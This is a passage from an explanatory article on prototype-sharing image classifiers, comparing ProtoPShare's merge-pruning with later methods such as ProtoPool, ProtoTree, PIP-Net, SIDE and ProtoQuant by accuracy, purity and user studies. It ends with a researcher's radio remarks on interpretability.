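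Everyone answered five questions, for a total of 285 answers:

| Answer | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pair chosen by activations | 195 | 68% |
| Pair chosen by distance | 61 | 21% |
| Impossible to decide | 29 | 10% |

This clear preference supports the decision to compare activations instead of vectors. However, the questionnaire had four versions with five questions each, so the participants judged at most 20 different comparisons. A few unusually good or bad pairs could have shifted the result considerably, and the preprint gives only the totals.

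The participants also saw only pairs near the top of each ranking. ProtoPShare merges these pairs first, and at that stage merging by distance is about as accurate. To get down to 400 prototypes, it also has to merge many less similar pairs. The study did not include those pairs, the large groups that result from repeated merging, or any cars.

No one compared a ProtoPShare explanation with a ProtoPNet explanation of the same prediction. The argument for sharing prototypes is that people can understand a network with 400 prototypes more easily than one with 2,000. Testing this would have required giving people both networks and checking, for instance, how well they could predict each network's answers or spot its mistakes.

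## How later work criticised and replaced merge-pruning

Four later methods from researchers at Jagiellonian University (ProtoPool, ProtoNCD, SIDE and ProtoQuant) also let classes share prototypes, but none of them merges prototypes that are already trained.

ProtoPool came first, in 2022. All four ProtoPShare authors worked on it with Michał Górszczak and Koryna Lewandowska. Rymarczyk and colleagues criticise ProtoPShare for needing a trained ProtoPNet before merging can begin, which lengthens training, but they don't object to the merged prototypes themselves. The two phases also conflict, because the separation term first pushes similar prototypes of different classes apart, and merge-pruning then has to find them again. A network that learns during training which classes share a prototype can avoid this conflict.

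### A pool of prototypes and ten slots per class

ProtoPool starts with a pool of 202 prototypes for the birds, none assigned to a species. Each species has ten slots, and training determines which prototype fills each one. At first, every prototype in the pool has the same probability of filling a given slot, about 0.005. The slot's score for an image is the sum of all the prototypes' activations, weighted by their probabilities. Training gradually shifts the probability towards prototypes that help classify the images.

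Each slot should end up with a single prototype, because nobody could interpret a blend of dozens. Simply picking the most probable prototype would achieve this, but gradient descent can't train through such an abrupt choice. ProtoPool therefore uses a smooth substitute called Gumbel-Softmax. It adds random noise to each prototype's score, divides the result by a number called the temperature, and converts the results into probabilities with the softmax function. Here is an invented example with three prototypes whose scores, including the noise, are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5:

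| Temperature | First prototype | Second prototype | Third prototype |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At a low temperature, nearly all of a slot's probability falls on one prototype, yet the formula remains smooth enough for training. For test images, the network rounds probabilities above 0.5 to 1 and all others to 0. Another loss term penalises overlap between the slots of one class, since otherwise the same prototype could fill all ten.

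ProtoPool also computes activations differently. ProtoPNet uses the highest of the 49 patch scores, so a prototype that matches blue sky all over the picture can score as high as one that matches a wing in one place. ProtoPool's focal similarity subtracts the average score from the highest. In one of the paper's examples, a prototype of black and white striped wings has a highest score of 6.10 and an average of 0.52, which gives 5.58. A sky prototype with patch scores near 6 everywhere would have a focal similarity close to zero.

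Focal similarity adds only 0.1 to 0.2 points of accuracy, so the main evidence for it is a user study. Forty participants gave 2,400 ratings of how salient the highlighted feature was, on a scale from 1 to 5. Prototypes trained with focal similarity averaged 3.66, compared with 2.85 for those trained without it. However, each question showed only one training image with its heat map, so the ratings don't measure whether a shared prototype means the same thing for every class that uses it, which is the main concern about sharing.

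### More accurate with fewer prototypes

ProtoPool is clearly more accurate than ProtoPShare with the ResNet backbones, although it has far fewer prototypes:

| Dataset | Backbone | ProtoPShare | Prototypes | ProtoPool | Prototypes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | ResNet-34 | 74.7% | 400 | 80.3% | 202 |
| Birds | ResNet-152 | 73.6% | 1,000 | 81.5% | 202 |
| Cars | ResNet-34 | 86.4% | 480 | 89.3% | 195 |

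It also beats the full-size ProtoPNet in all three cases. ProtoPShare therefore loses accuracy on birds because of its particular method, not because it shares prototypes.

ProtoPool's advantage over ProtoPShare does not hold for every backbone. *SIDE* (Dubovik, Struski and colleagues, 2025) lists ProtoPool at 73.6% on birds with DenseNet-121, about a point below ProtoPShare. TesNet, a variant of ProtoPNet with 2,000 unshared prototypes, is more accurate than ProtoPool on birds, reaching 82.7% with ResNet-34, although one of the paper's captions calls ProtoPool the most accurate prototype network on that dataset.

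How widely the classes share prototypes is less clear. Rymarczyk and colleagues report that a car prototype serves 2.73 classes on average. With 195 prototypes and 196 car models, that would give each model fewer than three distinct prototypes on average, even though it has ten slots. If every slot of a class held a different prototype, each prototype would serve about ten classes. Either many slots duplicate each other or never converge on a prototype, or the figure measures something else.

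### Sharing through a decision tree

ProtoTree appeared in December 2020, a month after the ProtoPShare preprint. It uses a similarly small number of prototypes but arranges them in a binary tree. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, place one prototype at each branching point. If the distance between the prototype and the nearest image patch is d, a share exp(−d) of the image goes right and the rest goes left. At a distance of 0.1, 90% goes right, and at a distance of 1, 37% does. Each leaf holds a probability for every class, and the prediction is the average of these probabilities across the leaves, weighted by the share of the image that reaches each leaf.

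All the classes below a branching point in the tree use its prototype, so they share prototypes without any merging. The bird tree starts with 511 prototypes and keeps 202 after pruning, which removes branches whose leaves hardly favour any class. It reaches 82.2% accuracy, and the car tree reaches 86.6% with 195 prototypes. After training, the network can follow only the most probable path with almost no loss of accuracy, so explaining a bird prediction takes at most nine prototypes.

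These results help explain why the baseline in the ProtoPShare experiments did poorly. That baseline shared all its prototypes from the start and trained with cross-entropy alone. ProtoTree does both too, yet is about 21 points more accurate on cars. Its larger backbone (ResNet-50 instead of ResNet-34) can hardly explain such a gap. More likely, the baseline failed because it connected every prototype to every class, with no mechanism for selecting among them. An experiment with ProtoPool supports this explanation. Its accuracy on cars falls from 88.9% to 64.5% when ordinary softmax replaces Gumbel-Softmax.

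The two teams disagree about whether a classifier should use the absence of a feature as evidence. A ProtoTree can identify a scarlet tanager by its red chest, its black wing and the lack of a black stripe near the eye. Nauta and colleagues consider using absent features an advantage because it saves prototypes and resembles how people play the guessing game "Guess Who?". Rymarczyk and colleagues object that the tree could call a bird a sparrow merely because it has no red feathers, long beak or wide wings, although many other species lack them too.

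Absence is informative when few candidates remain, as with the tanager, but an explanation based only on absences gives the user nothing to look at in the photograph. ProtoPool avoids such explanations by starting with a weight of 1 between each class and its own slots and 0 everywhere else.

### PIP-Net's objection

ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, ProtoPShare and ProtoPool all assume that a prototype stands for something a person would recognise as one feature. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues challenged this assumption in *PIP-Net* (2023). They argued that there is a "semantic gap" between what these networks treat as similar and what looks similar to people.

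They illustrate it with clip-art pictures of two children, who are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog and sad otherwise. A person would want one prototype for the sun and one for the dog. But a network that pulls all images of a class towards the same prototypes can learn a single prototype that responds to both, especially if training encourages it to use few prototypes.

ProtoPShare inherits any such mixed prototypes from its initial ProtoPNet. Merging probably wouldn't create the mixed sun-and-dog prototype, because separate sun and dog prototypes would activate differently whenever a picture contained only one of the two. Merging is more likely to confuse features that nearly always occur together, like a red crown and a barred wing.

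To measure the gap, Nauta and colleagues took the ten image patches most similar to each bird prototype and checked how often they contained the same body part, using part locations that come with the dataset. They call this share the prototype's purity. On test images, the averages were as follows:

| Method | Purity |
| --- | --- |
| ProtoTree | 0.14 |
| ProtoPool | 0.36 |
| ProtoPShare | 0.43 |
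| ProtoPNet | 0.46 |
| PIP-Net with ResNet-50 | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net with ConvNeXt | 0.93 |

ProtoPShare's purity score of 0.43 is almost as good as ProtoPNet's and better than ProtoPool's, but it only covers the prototypes that survive merging and can't detect a bad merge. In the best version of ProtoPShare, a surviving prototype doesn't change when it absorbs another, so it keeps its ten nearest patches. Its purity is therefore the same whether the absorbed prototype matched it or was unrelated.

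Nauta and colleagues point out that a prototype with low purity can still make sense to people, such as one for "anything bright blue", which doesn't belong to one body part. Still, an average purity below one half is hard to reconcile with the idea that each prototype stands for a particular head or wing.

PIP-Net's remedy is to teach the network about similarity before it learns the classes. It makes two altered copies of each photograph, for instance with different colours, and trains the network to assign matching patches in both copies to the same prototype. The network thus learns to treat a beak in both copies as the same thing, as a person would. Classes then share the prototypes through a layer of non-negative weights, most of which training drives to zero. With ConvNeXt, PIP-Net reaches 84.3% accuracy on birds with 495 prototypes, without merging.

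### How far the user study answers it

ProtoPShare's user study comes closest to answering this criticism, although it predates it by more than two years. But participants only chose the more consistent of two pairs, and one pair can easily be more consistent than another without showing a single recognisable feature.

Rymarczyk and colleagues would have needed an absolute test to answer PIP-Net's objection. They could have shown people the patches that most strongly activate a merged prototype, mixed with patches from the prototypes it absorbed, and asked whether one word described them all. The 18 bright bellies would probably pass, but it is unknown whether most of the 400 bird prototypes would.

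### Fewer prototypes or shorter explanations?

Nauta and colleagues also distinguished the number of prototypes in the whole network from the number used in a single prediction, which ProtoPShare had treated as one quantity. Merging mainly reduces the number in the network. A species that had ten prototypes before merging still has about ten afterwards, but now shares them with other species. This makes the whole network easier to survey, but someone checking one prediction has nearly as many prototypes to examine as before.

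SIDE, by Dubovik and colleagues, reduces the number of prototypes connected to each class. Rymarczyk, Struski and Tabor co-wrote the paper, but Zieliński did not. Instead of merging prototypes, SIDE shares them between classes through sparse weights and prunes the connections between prototypes and classes. No weight can be negative, and a weight that reaches zero stays there. After a first round of training, the method keeps only the largest weights, a few per class on average, and then trains the network further to recover the lost accuracy.

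With DenseNet-121, SIDE has 266 bird prototypes, uses 5.5 of them per prediction and reaches 82.0% accuracy. The same table lists ProtoPShare with 400 prototypes and 74.7% accuracy, but ProtoPShare had 1,000 prototypes with this backbone, so the difference in size is larger than the table shows. SIDE's examples of sharing are easy to follow. For instance, one prototype for large, pointy ears is shared by the Chihuahua, the Basenji and the Pembroke corgi.

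### Reusing prototypes for new classes

*ProtoNCD* (2024), by Michalski, Rymarczyk and colleagues, including Zieliński, extends prototype sharing to classes without labels. A network is given labelled photographs of 100 bird species and unlabelled photographs of 100 others, which it has to sort into species. It first learns 101 prototypes from the known species. It then gets 101 more, and each new species can use old prototypes, new ones or both. For instance, the network can explain a group of scarlet tanager photographs partly by the black wings and forked tail that it learned from the hooded oriole.

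The paper builds directly on ProtoPool's pool and slots and merely cites ProtoPShare. Merge-pruning would fit the task poorly because it would have to learn separate prototypes for the unknown species before looking for matches.

Reusing old prototypes in ProtoNCD helps most when they stay fixed, with 44.7% accuracy on the new species, compared with 37.7% when they can change. Michalski and colleagues describe ProtoNCD's performance as level with the leading non-interpretable methods. That is generous, since the best of those methods reaches 73.3% over all 200 species and ProtoNCD reaches 59.4%.

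### Testing whether explanations are correct

FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds, lets researchers test directly whether an explanation identifies the parts that affected the prediction, which these accuracies do not measure. Researchers can delete a beak or a tail and see how much the logit falls. One of the FunnyBirds scores compares the parts' order of importance in the explanation with their order by how much the logit falls when each is deleted. A score of 1 means the two orders match, 0.5 means they are unrelated and 0 means one is the reverse of the other.

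FunnyBirds' makers had given ProtoPNet a score of 0.24, which would mean that its explanations ranked the parts roughly backwards. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, blamed the rectangles that the benchmark used to mark matching regions, which often cover most of the bird, and replaced them with more precise heat maps. They later found an error in the benchmark's published code. Correcting it accounts for most of the improvement, raising the score to 0.75 with rectangles, and heat maps raise it further to 0.83.

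They tested only ProtoPNet and cite ProtoPShare just as an example of a user study, but the approach would suit merged networks well. Deleting a bird's crown while leaving its wing would reveal a prototype that had come to represent both.

A year later, Zieliński co-wrote *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 papers on part-prototype models, the family that ProtoPNet started. The review found no agreement among researchers on how to evaluate these models' explanations. It lists ProtoPShare as a pruning method that reduces redundant prototypes, alongside ProtoPool's pooling and ProtoTree's hierarchy. In the reviewers' view, none of these methods identifies the best number of prototypes, because fewer are easier to survey while more let the network learn more meaningful ones.

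In their review, Elhadri and colleagues write that prototype-based models "are not intrinsically interpretable in practice", because nothing in their training ensures that a prototype has a meaning people understand. This is a considerable retreat from the early papers, in which a network counted as interpretable because its predictions passed through prototypes. Elhadri and colleagues still see a future for pruning, and suggest that networks could add and remove prototypes automatically during training.

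### A fixed vocabulary of prototypes

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026), with Zieliński again a co-author, drops the idea that prototypes should start out belonging to classes. The method keeps a pretrained backbone unchanged and learns a list of vectors, called a codebook, by vector quantization. Each patch is matched to the vector that points in the most similar direction, and each vector moves towards the patches matched to it. This stage uses no class labels. Afterwards, a layer of non-negative weights connects the vectors, which serve as prototypes, to the classes.

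Any class can use any prototype here, so sharing needs no merging. There is also no separation term to push look-alikes apart. But the number of prototypes is no longer the main concern. The recommended codebook has ten times as many entries as classes, or 2,000 for the bird dataset, the same number as ProtoPNet had.

ProtoQuant offers stability instead. Janusz and colleagues altered parts of photographs that should not affect the prediction and measured how much accuracy fell. ProtoPNet lost 8.2 points, ProtoPool 4.8 and ProtoQuant 1.7 with a ConvNeXt backbone. Quantization can't explain the whole gap because the backbones differ, and the team attributes part of the stability to the unchanged backbone.

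Purity has changed little since ProtoPShare. ProtoQuant scores 0.47, and its paper lists ProtoPShare at 0.43, a figure taken from PIP-Net. Janusz and colleagues also show that much of PIP-Net's high score comes from a finer grid of patches. Its purity drops from 0.93 to 0.34 on the usual 7 × 7 grid with most of the backbone frozen.

### Zieliński's public statements

The grant that Zieliński leads funded both ProtoNCD and the FunnyBirds study, though its public summary doesn't mention ProtoPShare or merging. According to NCN, the project aims to develop numerical measures that reduce the need for costly user studies, and to reuse what a model has already learned, which saves electricity. It also aims to make models rate similarity as people do. A bird classifier, for example, should rate the features of two sparrows as more alike than those of a sparrow and an albatross.

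Zieliński spoke about how AI models reach decisions in Radio Kraków's *Co „widzi” chatbot?* ("What does a chatbot 'see'?"), a programme from May 2026 or earlier. He said that researchers can't examine closed systems such as ChatGPT from the inside but can analyse how open models decide. He warned that chatbots sometimes make correct decisions for the wrong reasons. He also said that models can carry biases from their training, and gave the example of Chinese models that answer questions about Tiananmen Square in line with the Chinese authorities' position.

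He and the doctoral student Adam Wróbel presented DAVE there, a method that marks the parts of an image that matter most for a model's decision. Wróbel, who also worked on ProtoQuant, called it an attribution method, which makes it closer to saliency maps than to prototypes. Radio Kraków reports that the team is developing it with the Max Planck Institute to explain transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots.
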